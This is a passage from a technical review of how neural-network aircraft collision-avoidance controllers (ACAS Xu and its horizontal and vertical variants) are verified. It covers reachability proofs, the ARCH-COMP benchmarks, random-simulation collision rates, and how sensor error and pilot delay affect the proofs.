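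The geometry at step 142 counts against a sensible change of sides. The intruder is 52 ft to the left of the line straight behind the ownship, but its heading points 3° to the right, so in straight flight it would overtake about 300 ft to the right. The ownship should therefore keep turning left:

| Advisory held from step 142 | Closest distance (ft) |
|---|---|
| Strong left | about 980 |
| Weak left | about 700 |
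| Strong right (the networks' choice) | about 460 |
| None (straight flight) | about 300 |

The strong right turn moves the ownship about 740 ft sideways before the intruder arrives, but the first 280 ft only bring it to the intruder's track. The reversal therefore caused the NMAC, and the choice looks like an error whatever advisory the table gives. It is less certain that the jump in the input caused the reversal. One could test this by feeding the network a bearing of −180.61°, which is the same direction as 179.39° without the jump, although the network was not trained on such inputs. Training a second network on the sine and cosine of the bearing would be a better test.

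The other three traces also cross this line, all without a change of advisory. In the slow-ownship encounter this happens one second before the end and makes no difference. In the tail chase and the fast-ownship encounter, the intruder moves from behind-left to behind-right while the ownship is turning right, so the ownship is then turning towards it. If the ownship had stopped turning then, the aircraft would have passed about 2,800 ft apart in the tail chase, and in the fast-ownship encounter they would have been about 2,950 ft apart at tau = 0. The networks should have ended the turn in these two encounters, whereas in the encounter where they reversed the turn, they should have continued it. Fixing only the jump in bearing might therefore not have helped in the tail chase or the fast-ownship encounter.

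### Where the search found no collision

Since many of the NMACs involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and left the intruder's speed free. On a grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, every partition came back safe. The number of partitions follows from the grid:

$$16\ \text{positions}\times 4\times 24\ \text{speeds}\times 240\ \text{headings}\times 5\ \text{advisories}\times 2\ \text{tau rules}=3{,}686{,}400$$

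The run took about 32 minutes, or 68 hours of virtual CPU time. Partitions took 0.07 seconds of CPU time on average, but the slowest took 63 seconds. At that average, covering the whole operating range would take about three hours on the same machine, or perhaps nine if slow ownships are harder to analyse. A complete proof on this grid would therefore have been practical if the networks had been safe everywhere.

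The proof applies to networks that receive rounded states, and it checks positions only once a second, so it doesn't cover the public networks as they are. The gap between checks is probably less serious than it sounds, because the proof includes every starting distance. If two aircraft enter and leave the circle between checks, the proof also covers nearly the same encounter started a fraction of a second later, which puts them inside the circle at a check unless the small shift changes the advisories or turns enough to prevent it. That is possible at closing speeds of up to 2,400 ft/s.

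A more serious gap concerns altitude, because Bak and Tran search for only two kinds of encounter, those in which tau is zero throughout and those in which it reaches zero at the exact moment of the NMAC. They therefore miss encounters in which the intruder descends to the ownship's altitude, levels off and comes within 500 ft ten seconds later. Julian and Kochenderfer cover this case for HorizontalCAS because their search continues after tau reaches zero. Bak and Tran's backward search could include it by allowing tau to stay at zero for any number of steps before it starts to rise, though this would add branches.

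The speeds also limit the practical value of the result. An ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s is flying at 592 to 711 knots, which is faster than an airliner cruises and faster than most unmanned aircraft ever fly. But the networks do fail at speeds just below this band. When Bak and Tran tried 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was unsafe, and refining the grid led to the fast-ownship counterexample at 964.1 ft/s. At equal altitude, the rounded system was still safe in this lower band. They also mention an NMAC at equal altitude with the ownship at 881.6 ft/s, but give no trace of it.

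Bak and Tran still found a collision, the slow-intruder encounter, when they restricted the intruder to low speeds. The ratio of intruder speed to ownship speed may explain the pattern better than either speed alone. The ratio is 7.9, 9.6, 1.24 and 3.5 in the four traces, but it cannot exceed 1.2 when the ownship flies at 1,000 ft/s or more, because the networks' speed range ends at 1,200 ft/s. A proof for all encounters in which the intruder is no faster than the ownship would cover far more realistic traffic than a proof for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, but Bak and Tran do not report trying one.

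### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran also simulated the original networks on random encounters, under the same ideal assumptions, to see what the search adds. The aircraft started 60,760 to 63,160 ft apart, with angles and speeds drawn uniformly from their full ranges. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches at equal altitude and 100 with tau starting between 25 and 160 seconds. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, as many as an earlier evaluation of the networks used.

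An average batch contained 17.07 NMACs at equal altitude and 0.07 with tau counting down. Most of the drop comes from timing. Tau has 136 possible starting values, so the chance that vertical separation runs out in exactly the right second is less than 1%, and this alone would reduce 17.07 to about 0.13. The figure of 0.07 is not very precise because it is based on only seven NMACs in 150 million encounters.

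At equal altitude, one random encounter in 88,000 ends in an NMAC. Sheikhi and Bak later found a similar rate, about eight in a million, in a new run. Random simulation can therefore quickly show that the networks are unsafe, without any formal method. Simulating 88,000 encounters takes roughly ten million network runs, or a few seconds of computing at the speed Jia and Rinard measured on one core.

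The rate also gives some idea of how much the networks help. If two aircraft start 62,000 ft apart at a random bearing and fly straight, the chance that they pass within 500 ft of each other is 500/(62,000π), or 0.26%. That would be about 3,850 NMACs per batch. With the networks there are 17, about 1/200 as many, even counting the ones the networks cause. This is not an estimate of risk in real airspace, where speeds and headings are far from uniform and intruders manoeuvre.

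Bak and Tran argue that simulation misses the extremes, and compare the speeds:

| | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, equal altitude (ft/s) | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, tau counting down (ft/s) | 343.0 | 964.1 |
| Slowest intruder in an NMAC, equal altitude (ft/s) | 927.6 | 390.1 |

The two rows on the ownship are convincing, but the row on the intruder is inconsistent. The paper reports a mean intruder speed of 997.8 ft/s in the simulated NMACs, with a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s. If every speed lay between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s, the standard deviation could be at most 119 ft/s with that mean, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

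The minimum is the figure most likely to be wrong. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations with the intruder at 695 ft/s and the ownship at 109 ft/s, varying only the intruder's heading, and 0.23% ended in an NMAC. Simulation can evidently find NMACs with intruders slower than 927.6 ft/s, at least when the ownship is slow, though it may still miss those at 390.1 ft/s.

By the paper's own figures, the intruder averaged 997.8 ft/s in the simulated NMACs and the ownship 133.4 ft/s, close to the bottom of its range. The paper mistakenly swaps the two aircraft when it says that in most of these NMACs the intruder was slow and the ownship fast.

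Uniform sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare NMACs. A search that concentrated its samples around earlier near misses would find them much sooner, but it still could not show that there are none. The backward search did show that there are none for the rounded networks at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s.

### 60.6 seconds and 227 CPU-hours

To compare their method with the cell method, Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the HorizontalCAS values, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. Their method proved all 38,400 partitions safe in 60.6 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer's network queries for HorizontalCAS had taken 227 CPU-hours.

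These figures cannot be compared directly, because 60.6 seconds is elapsed time on 128 virtual CPUs, or about 2.2 hours of virtual CPU time. The backward search therefore took roughly 100 times less CPU time, rather than the 13,500 times less that dividing the published figures would suggest. The difference is still large, and the ACAS Xu networks have more than twice as many units as the HorizontalCAS networks.

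The HorizontalCAS proof covers the networks as they are, without a rounding step, and gives a minimum separation, whereas the backward search determines only whether the aircraft can come within 500 ft of each other. Julian and Kochenderfer could also reuse their network queries for other limits on the motion, but the backward search must be rerun whenever the motion changes.

The backward search assumes an intruder that never turns, as does the HorizontalCAS proof, except in the version with retrained networks. As Bak and Tran describe it, the backward search could not handle an uncertain turn rate, because each step back in time multiplies the whole set of states by a single matrix.

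At ownship speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, the rounded ACAS Xu networks are safe in both vertical cases that the search covers, so they do not fail for every slow ownship.

### What "early prototype" limits

Bak and Tran's paper has two titles. One describes the "Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu" as unsafe. The other, used in the proceedings of the May 2022 NASA Formal Methods symposium in Pasadena, adds "Early Prototype" after "ACAS Xu", which limits the claim to networks trained on an early version of the lookup table.

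The four traces do not establish that the networks introduced a fault that the table did not have, although both titles still suggest this by calling compression unsafe. Because the table weighs the risk of an NMAC against a penalty for alerts, it can allow an NMAC in some encounters even without compression. In the earlier simulations with noise, the table and the networks had almost the same rate of NMACs.

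Replaying the four starting states with the prototype table would show which of the NMACs the compression caused, but that table is not public. Boniol and colleagues have the certified tables, and 351 lookups in them would show whether the certified logic resolves the four encounters.

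## The ARCH benchmarks for closed-loop collision avoidance

Each group so far chose its own encounters, assumptions and computer, so the running times are hard to compare. The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) holds a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. One category covers neural network controllers in closed loop and includes a collision avoidance system.

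### How the competition works

The category began in 2019, when Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues published a first set of problems in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. The problems included a pendulum, a quadrotor and a car's cruise control, but none involved two aircraft. The group argued that the field needed shared examples because simply joining a neural network tool to a tool for differential equations badly overestimates the reachable set.

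*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round. Participants choose the problems in an online forum, and the organisers run every tool on the same server. A tool can verify a case, falsify it or leave it unknown. The round does not aim to rank the tools, and Sasaki and colleagues warn that the choice of problems may favour some of them. The developers also tune their settings for each problem, so the published times are for runs set up by experts who knew the problem in advance.

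The 2026 round had four tools and twelve problems. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach compute reachable sets for controllers that act at fixed intervals. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as if it acted continuously. NNV, the star-set tool that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used on their ten encounters, took part in 2025 but not in 2026.

### The VCAS problem

The collision avoidance problem, VCAS, comes from VerticalCAS, which Julian and Kochenderfer analysed with their cell method. Its nine networks take the same inputs and have five hidden layers of 20 units each. Tau is again the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

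At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the ownship and flying level. The ownship is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s, tau is 25 seconds, and the previous advisory is COC. The networks issue an advisory at each one-second step. The tool must show that the aircraft are more than 100 ft apart in altitude after each of the first ten steps.

With *g* = 32.2 ft/s², the pilot can choose an acceleration of −*g*/8, 0 or *g*/8 under COC. After a first instruction to climb or descend, the choices are *g*/4, 7*g*/24 or *g*/3 in the required direction. After a strengthened instruction, the acceleration is always *g*/3. Three choices at each of ten steps give up to 59,049 sequences. Tools that cannot follow them all may use a fixed rule, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder (the "worst" rule). The two rules and four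 descent rates make eight cases.

The printed definition contains two errors. It gives the target climb rates in feet per second instead of feet per minute, and its update rule adds one second to tau at each step, although the text says that tau decreases. CORA's plots correctly count tau down. The unit error probably does not affect the verdicts, because the aircraft reach their closest point within three steps, before the ownship could reach its target climb rate.

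### Results, and what the physics allows

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists VCAS results for CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach were run on the benchmark again in 2026. JuliaReach used only the middle acceleration. Wherever two tools were run on the same case, in either year, their results agreed.

| Descent rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration | Smallest separation if the ownship climbs at *g*/3 from the first second (ft) |
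|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified | 111.5 |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified | 105.5 |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified | 99.5 |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified | 91.8 |

The last column is not in the reports. It follows from the equations of motion and applies to an intruder that starts 129 ft below. If the ownship descends at *s* ft/s and accelerates upwards at *a*, the separation after *k* seconds is

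$$129 - s\,k + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,k^2$$

For *s* = 25.5 and *a* = *g*/3 = 10.73 ft/s², the separation after two seconds is 129 − 51 + 21.5 = 99.5 ft. Because no acceleration in the problem exceeds *g*/3, no sequence of advisories could satisfy the requirement at 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s, so four of the five falsified cases provide no information about the networks.

The advisories do matter in the fifth case, at 22.5 ft/s with the worst acceleration. Climbing at *g*/4 throughout brings the aircraft within 97.7 ft of each other after three seconds. If the networks had strengthened the climb after one second, the smallest separation would have been 101.4 ft.

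A falsified case is not an NMAC either. Ten steps after the start, tau is still 15 seconds, so the aircraft are well apart horizontally when they come within 100 ft in altitude. The benchmark requires vertical separation well before the aircraft are close horizontally, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS requires it only from tau = 0 onwards. An ownship that descends to 92 ft above the intruder and then climbs for another 20 seconds therefore fails the benchmark without creating any danger.

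The three verified cases also cover less than the original requirement, which applies to every choice the pilot might make. Under the worst rule, the pilot uses the acceleration that is worst for the next second. But the networks react to the climb rate, and a stronger climb now might keep them from issuing a strengthened instruction later. Checking only the weakest response does not rule this out.

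The cases are also easy for the tools. In 2026, no tool took more than 0.4 seconds on any of them, and NNV took 3.4 to 5.4 seconds in 2025. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one advisory is possible over the whole set, so in the cases it verified, the computed sets, which start only 4 ft wide, never straddled a boundary between advisories. VCAS therefore doesn't test how well a tool handles branching, which is the main difficulty for the ACAS Xu networks.

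### Exact encoding with integer variables

Akintunde and colleagues had already verified a closed-loop version of VerticalCAS with a different method, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note in their star-set study. Akintunde and colleagues' tool, VENMAS, uses mixed-integer linear programming, which searches for a solution to a set of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Clavière and colleagues later compared VENMAS with their own tool.

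The standard encoding gives each ReLU a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input *x* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, its output *y* satisfies

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le x-l\,(1-\delta),\qquad y\le u\,\delta$$

The constraints force *y* = *x* when δ = 1 and *y* = 0 when δ = 0. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle that the faster star-set method uses, so the encoding is exact only because δ must be a whole number.

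VCAS suits this approach because, for a given acceleration, the next altitude and climb rate are linear in the current ones. Further 0–1 variables can pick the pilot's acceleration and the advisory with the best score. The solver can then search all the pilot's choices at once for a state inside the 100 ft band, and finding none proves that no choice leads there. But one network has 100 ReLUs, so ten one-second steps need up to 1,000 such variables for the ReLUs, and each extra second adds up to 100 more. This may explain why VENMAS was slow over long horizons in Clavière and colleagues' comparison.

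### The horizontal benchmark

At the 2023 workshop, Sheikhi and Bak proposed a horizontal counterpart that uses the 45 public ACAS Xu networks. They judged that existing tools could not check the full operating range, so they defined eight tests, T1 to T8, that let more and more of the starting state vary. In every test, the intruder starts 60,760 to 63,160 ft away, just outside the range at which the networks act, and the ownship flies straight under COC.

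They include two aircraft models. The Dubins model has three variables per aircraft. The F-16 model has 16, including the engine's lag and the internal states of the low-level controllers. Its equations are nonlinear and take different forms in different parts of the state space. The simulated F-16 turns by banking, and Sheikhi and Bak found by experiment which bank angles produce turns of 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. In a coordinated turn, the required bank angle depends on speed. At 700 ft/s, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second needs a bank of about 49°. The F-16 takes time to roll into that bank, whereas a Dubins aircraft turns at the full rate immediately.

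The F-16 model is much harder for set-based tools to analyze, and the exact matrix update that Bak and Tran rely on does not apply to it. Sheikhi and Bak report collision rates only for the Dubins model. Many of those collisions might not occur with the F-16 model, since in four of the eight tests the ownship flies at a fixed speed of 109 to 133 ft/s (65 to 79 knots), well below an F-16's landing speed.

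### Collision rates, and which units they are in

Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations of each test with a straight-flying intruder:

| Test | What varies | Fixed speeds, ownship / intruder (ft/s) | NMACs with tau = 0 (%) | NMACs with tau above 25 at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | 111 / 1,019 | 0.2333 | 0 |
| T2 | both speeds | none | 0.5963 | 0 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 109 / 695 | 0.2258 | 0 |
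| T4 | position, heading | 133 / 1,194 | 0.0687 | 0.0003 |
| T5 | position, intruder's speed | 113 / varies | 0.0258 | 0.0005 |
| T6 | both speeds, heading | none | 0.0022 | 0 |
| T7 | position, both speeds | none | 0.0004 | 0 |
| T8 | position, both speeds, heading | none | 0.0008 | 0 |

The paper's column headings give these rates in percent, but its captions describe them as collisions per million simulations. Percent must be correct, because a million simulations cannot produce 0.0008 collisions. A rate of 0.0008% is eight collisions per million, which is close to the rate of about 11 per million in Bak and Tran's simulations. With so few events, the difference could easily be chance.

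The rates fall from T2 to T8 mainly because of the values that the tests fix. Where Sheikhi and Bak fix the ownship's speed, they set it close to the bottom of its range, and the intruder speeds they fix are well above it. Most of the NMACs in Bak and Tran's simulations had speeds similar to these. When the speeds vary, the tests include many encounters that the networks handle well. Only T8 samples the whole operating range, so only its rate describes the system in general.

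The networks help little in the dangerous corner that T1 covers. Straight flight would again give a collision rate of about 0.26%, or about 0.18% if the simulation checked positions only once a second at T1's closing speed of roughly 1,100 ft/s. The networks' rate of 0.2333% lies between these, so they achieve almost no reduction overall, though they may prevent some collisions and cause others. In T8, their rate is about 1/320 of the straight-flight rate.

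Every test has a nonzero NMAC rate at tau = 0, so all eight safety claims are false there and no tool could verify them. Sheikhi and Bak call the properties difficult to falsify by random simulation, but on average it produces an NMAC after about 170 runs in T2 and about 125,000 in T8. They are right that full verification of T8 is "currently out of reach", but because the claim is false, not for the reason they had in mind. A tool could still usefully divide the starting states into proved and unproved regions, as Clavière and colleagues did.

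The column for tau counting down looks more promising, with no NMACs in six tests, but T8 is also unsafe there because it includes the starting states of the three collisions in T4 and the five in T5. The other five tests without NMACs are undecided. The zeros for T1 to T3 are surprising. If tau started at a random value between 25 and 160 seconds, as in Bak and Tran's simulations, the timing alone would still leave about 17 of T1's 2,333 collisions. Sheikhi and Bak don't say how they chose tau. If they held it at one value in each test, the timing may have ruled out a collision every time, and the zeros would be weak evidence of safety.

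Repeating the tests requires the published code as well as the paper. T2, T3 and T6 fix the intruder's starting position, but the table gives only its distance, not its bearing. Several of the fixed headings are above π, although the paper defines the range as −π to π. Subtracting 2π brings them into range, but it is unclear whether the angle is relative to the ownship's heading or to the x-axis.

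### Intruders that turn

Sheikhi and Bak also ran each test at tau = 0 with an intruder that holds one turn throughout. The rates below are again in percent:

| Test | Strong left | Weak left | Straight | Weak right | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.3685 | 1.0607 | 0.2333 | 0.0000 | 0.5135 |
| T2 | 0.5203 | 0.1924 | 0.5963 | 0.2210 | 0.9920 |
| T3 | 2.1898 | 0.5347 | 0.2258 | 0.4785 | 1.8466 |
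| T4 | 0.2125 | 0.4414 | 0.0687 | 0.2794 | 0.1725 |
| T5 | 0.2597 | 0.1038 | 0.0258 | 0.1404 | 0.1357 |
| T6 | 0.1680 | 0.1067 | 0.0022 | 0.1064 | 0.1333 |
| T7 | 0.0766 | 0.0940 | 0.0004 | 0.0764 | 0.00009 |
| T8 | 0.0411 | 0.0583 | 0.0008 | 0.0599 | 0.0450 |

The 0.00009 in T7 must be a misprint, since it would mean 0.9 of a collision.

In T8, a turning intruder raises the rate by a factor of 50 to 75. Left and right turns give nearly the same rates, as the symmetric geometry requires, and the remaining differences are consistent with chance. The increase shows how much the networks benefit from the assumption that the intruder flies straight, and every proof for the public ACAS Xu networks so far depends on that assumption.

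The size of the factor is less certain than its direction. An intruder in a steady turn circles back every two or four minutes and can make another pass, so the number of passes depends on how long each simulation runs, which the paper does not state. A steady turn is also unusual for ordinary traffic.

Sheikhi and Bak propose a harder version in which the intruder can choose a new turn at every step. They say the outcome is unclear if the intruder is slower than the ownship, and that case would be an interesting problem for a verification tool. Another variant lets the speeds change by up to 5 ft/s each second, and others add sensor noise and delayed turns.

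### The horizontal problem has not entered the competition

The competition used the same twelve problems in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and VCAS is the only one about collision avoidance between aircraft. The ten encounters of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues are not among the twelve. Sasaki and colleagues do not cite Sheikhi and Bak's proposal, and no competition tool has reported a result for any of T1 to T8, though someone may have tried them outside the competition.

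Over the same period, the tools improved mostly in speed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speedups of up to a factor of ten on some problems. From 2024 to 2025 the returning tools verified only one additional case, and from 2025 to 2026 the verdicts hardly changed.

Turning motion is probably not the reason the benchmarks omit the horizontal problem. One of the twelve problems models a car that steers and changes speed, with the same sines and cosines as the Dubins model, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verified it in 7 to 11 seconds in 2026. But that car starts from a tiny box of states, and its single network outputs steering and acceleration directly, whereas an ACAS Xu controller switches networks according to its last advisory. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cited this switching as the reason that, to their knowledge, only NNV and nnenum could handle their encounters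 without modification. Even for VCAS, the developers of CORA and JuliaReach had to write custom algorithms, because neither tool supports several controllers in discrete time.

The length of the encounters would be another obstacle. The VCAS benchmark lasts ten decisions, while even the shortest collision that Bak and Tran traced took about a minute. Most of the tools cannot verify the competition's cart-and-pole problem, which has 500 decisions in ten seconds, and CORA verified it only with each side of the starting box reduced to 40% of its original length.

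Sasaki and colleagues would like harder problems with larger networks and more complex motion. T1 to T8 are all unsafe at tau = 0, so a safety proof would need different starting states. The speeds used in the HorizontalCAS proof would be a reasonable choice, because Bak and Tran's proof at those speeds covers only the rounded ACAS Xu networks.

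## Sensor error, pilot delay and inexact turns

The benchmark tests T1 to T8 assume perfect sensors, an immediate response and exact turns, as Bak and Tran did when they found the collisions. In practice, sensors measure the intruder's position with some error, remote pilots take time to react, and no aircraft turns at exactly 3 degrees per second. An analysis that allows for these imperfections but still includes the ideal case will reach all the same states and possibly others. The public ACAS Xu networks therefore remain unsafe, and every proof that succeeded under ideal conditions has to be repeated.

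### Where each imperfection enters the calculation

In each second the network sees a measured state and the aircraft moves from the true one. With *s* for the true state, *e* for the measurement error and *u* for the turn rate or acceleration that the aircraft actually flies,

$$a_k = \text{advisory of } N(s_k+e_k),\qquad s_{k+1}=F(s_k,u_k)$$

Sensor error changes only the left-hand equation. For a cell *c* and a set *E* of possible errors, the analysis must include every advisory the network gives at any point *s* + *e*, with *s* in *c* and *e* in *E*. It then moves the original cell under each of those advisories, because the error widens the set of network inputs but not the set of true states.

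With pilot delay, *u* comes from an older advisory, so the analysis has to track earlier advisories. A delay of exactly one period adds nothing to track, because the previous advisory is already an input to the networks. With a delay of three seconds, the nine VerticalCAS advisories give up to 729 sequences for each geometry instead of nine, although many never occur.

Inexact turns replace the single value of *u* with an interval, which enlarges the region each cell can reach. Pilot delay and inexact turns do not change the cell method's network queries, but sensor error does.

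| Study | Sensor error | Delay | Response to an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, VerticalCAS | none | up to 3 s | within 5 ft/s² of the average, without delay |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 5% of range, not proved safe | none | exact, or within 0.2 degrees per second for retrained networks |
| Irfan and colleagues | none | none | within 0.1 degrees per second |
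| Clavière and colleagues | none | always 1 s | exact |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | none | none | exact |
| Bak and Tran | none | none | exact |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Gaussian, size not given | none | exact |
| Katz and colleagues | none | 1 s | random, sometimes the wrong way |

Bak and Tran's backward search could probably handle sensor error, but not an uncertain turn rate. To handle sensor error, it would have to run the networks on every grid state that the error could produce, and the pieces it keeps would overlap, so it would branch more.

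### Three seconds of pilot delay

Julian and Kochenderfer modeled pilot delay for VerticalCAS in both of their 2019 papers. At each second, the pilot may follow any advisory from the previous three seconds. With this delay, the computed reachable set contained NMACs at tau = 0, which they attributed to repeated reversals.

Suppose the ownship is slightly below the intruder. VerticalCAS advises a descent, but the pilot is still climbing and ends up slightly above the intruder. The system then switches its advice to a climb, just as the pilot begins to follow the first advisory and descend. The ownship drops below the intruder again, and the cycle repeats.

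A simplified rule, which advises a climb whenever the ownship is above the intruder and a descent whenever it is below, shows how long this can last. The pilot accelerates at 12.2 ft/s², the average for a first instruction:

| Second | Height above intruder (ft) | Climb rate (ft/s) | Advisory issued | Advisory the pilot follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −12.2 | climb | climb (new) |
| 1 | −5.1 | 0 | descend | climb (1 s old) |
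| 2 | 1.0 | 12.2 | climb | descend (1 s old) |
| 3 | 7.1 | 0 | climb | descend (2 s old) |
| 4 | 1.0 | −12.2 | climb | climb (new) |

The state at second 4 is the same as at second 0, so the ownship can stay within about 7 ft of the intruder's altitude forever.

To break the cycle, Julian and Kochenderfer forbade a second reversal. The analysis counts reversals along with the recent advisories, and the system keeps its previous advisory whenever the network would reverse again. The computed set then contained no NMAC at tau = 0. The table suggests that the rule works because all new advisories after the one permitted reversal point the same way, so three seconds later the pilot has no contrary advisory left to follow.

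The pilot in this model is worse than a slow one. In the table, the pilot obeys a new advisory at second 0 and then goes back to older ones, whereas a pilot with a constant lag never goes back to an instruction older than the last one obeyed. Suppose a pilot with a constant three-second lag starts 25 ft below the intruder and climbs at 10 ft/s. Under the simplified rule, with climb and descent rates limited to 25 ft/s, the ownship leaves the 100 ft band after about 14 seconds and two reversals. If the second reversal is forbidden, it takes about 15 seconds. So the ban makes the proof possible, but it may do little for ordinary slow pilots.

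The ban could also do harm. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level, but a second reversal may be the right response to one that changes its climb rate, a case Julian and Kochenderfer did not test. They also show the delayed sets only at tau = 0, so these trials do not cover an intruder that then stays directly above or below.

Julian and Kochenderfer describe the ban as an online cost, a penalty that the system adds to an advisory's score after the table or network has produced it, but in the proof the ban is absolute. Julian and colleagues had found that online costs changed the advisories of their ACAS Xu networks less than the table's. Their training method pushes the best score up and the others down, which widens the gap a penalty has to overcome. A penalty tuned on the table might therefore let a network reverse twice.

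The networks gave more reversals than the table, and training them on the advisories that the table gives after the online costs are applied corrected much of this. In 10 million simulated encounters, reversals occurred in 2.70% with the table, 4.75% with the first set of 45 small networks and 3.14% with the final set, which is still about a sixth more than with the table.

### A 5% position error

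For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer widened each cell in both position coordinates by 5% of the distance to its centre before using ReluVal to find which advisories were possible. They added no error to the relative heading.

At a distance of 10,000 ft, a 5% error is 500 ft, which is the NMAC radius. An intruder on course to pass 400 ft to the left could appear likely to pass anywhere from 900 ft to the left to 100 ft to the right. At 50,000 ft, the edge of the system's range, the error is 2,500 ft in each direction.

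ReluVal took about a hundred times as long on the wider cells. The queries without sensor error had taken 227 CPU-hours, so the trial would have needed more than 20,000, or over two years on a single processor. Much of this computation was probably avoidable, because the earlier run had already listed the advisories for every original cell. Combining the lists for all the cells that a widened cell touches gives every advisory the network could issue there, possibly with a few extra, and requires no new queries.

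Querying the network more often would not have made the proof succeed, because in many cells the network could issue both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory was. The ownship in the reachability computation could therefore keep reversing its turn until it reached an NMAC. At the HorizontalCAS speeds, a head-on intruder 10,000 ft away arrives in about 26 seconds. In that time, an ownship that holds a strong left turn moves about 3,000 ft sideways, while one that alternates between strong left and strong right every second varies its heading by 3° and moves less than 140 ft.

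The error shrinks as the intruder approaches, but too slowly to help. At a range of 2,000 ft the error is only 100 ft, but about five seconds remain before the aircraft meet. A strong turn moves the ownship about 140 ft sideways in that time.

Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or forbidding repeated ones, as they did for VerticalCAS, but they report testing neither on HorizontalCAS. Banning second reversals would stop the alternation, but it would not guarantee that the one permitted reversal comes early enough or that the system ends up turning in the better direction.

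### Worst-case and random error

A reachability proof treats the error as an opponent who knows the network and picks the most damaging measurement every second, as in the game that Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe. Random errors rarely produce such a sequence. If each measurement in the head-on example were independently and equally likely to favour left or right, any particular sequence of 26 would have a probability of about one in 67 million, but the proof still has to cover it.

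In Julian and Kochenderfer's toy problem, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. In simulations, a large enough disturbance that always opposed the engine kept cars from reaching the top. When the disturbance was random, with an average of zero, its size did not affect the longest time the cars took to get there.

Real sensor errors lie somewhere between independent random errors and the worst case. A steady bias does not average out, so assuming independent errors may be too optimistic. But a steady bias also gives the network more consistent inputs and makes second-by-second reversals less likely, so the worst case may be too pessimistic.

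Julian and colleagues measured the average effect of noise in 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied geometry. The probability of an NMAC was 1.546 in 10,000 with the table and 1.272 in 10,000 with their single large network. If every encounter counted equally, these rates correspond to about 232 and 191 NMACs, which differ by roughly two standard errors. In the later run with 10 million encounters, the table and the final networks were practically equal.

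Both the table and the networks had NMACs under the simulated noise, so no sound method could prove either of them safe for all the simulated conditions. A proof has to assume smaller errors, as Julian and Kochenderfer acknowledge for pilot response, or bound the probability of an NMAC.

Gaussian noise has to be cut off at some limit, because no finite error set contains all of it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the intruder's position in their two scenarios and say they chose its mean and variance arbitrarily. They don't say where they cut the distribution off. If they cut it at three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of the 96 measurements in their first scenario falls outside the limit is about 23% for each coordinate. Their finding that the first scenario is safe therefore doesn't guarantee safety under this noise.

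### Bounding the probability instead

Katz and colleagues tested their probabilistic version of the cell method on nine VerticalCAS networks that, unlike those in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, also take the intruder's climb rate as an input. In each second the intruder accelerates upwards at *g*/8, downwards at *g*/8 or not at all, with equal probability. The ownship responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, which models a one-second delay. After an instruction to climb at 1,500 ft/min its acceleration is

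| Acceleration | Probability |
|---|---|
| *g*/3 upwards | 0.5 |
| *g*/2 upwards | 0.3 |
| *g*/3 downwards | 0.2 |

The pilot's acceleration averages *g*/4 upwards, but it is in the wrong direction 20% of the time. A worst-case proof could not allow such errors, because it would have to cover a pilot who always accelerates in the wrong direction.

The model's weak point is its assumption that pilot errors are independent from one second to the next, which makes the chance of a pilot going the wrong way for five seconds in a row 1 in 3,125. A real pilot who has misread an instruction may well keep misreading it for that long, so the model probably understates the risk from confusion, even though the method overestimates the NMAC probability within the model.

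Also covering the intruder's climb rate increased the number of cells, but splitting them only where advisories differ kept the computation manageable. Listing the possible advisories took 656 seconds on one processor. Katz and colleagues estimate that a uniform grid of the smallest cells would have taken 16,000 seconds.

Their calculation still assumes perfect sensors. Including random sensor error would require the probability of each advisory given the true state. Recent open-loop tools compute probabilities of this kind. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives guaranteed bounds on how often an ACAS Xu network violates the second Reluplex property when its inputs are uniformly random. On three networks, the upper and lower bounds came within 0.7 percentage points of each other in an hour, whereas an exact method needed at least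 four hours.

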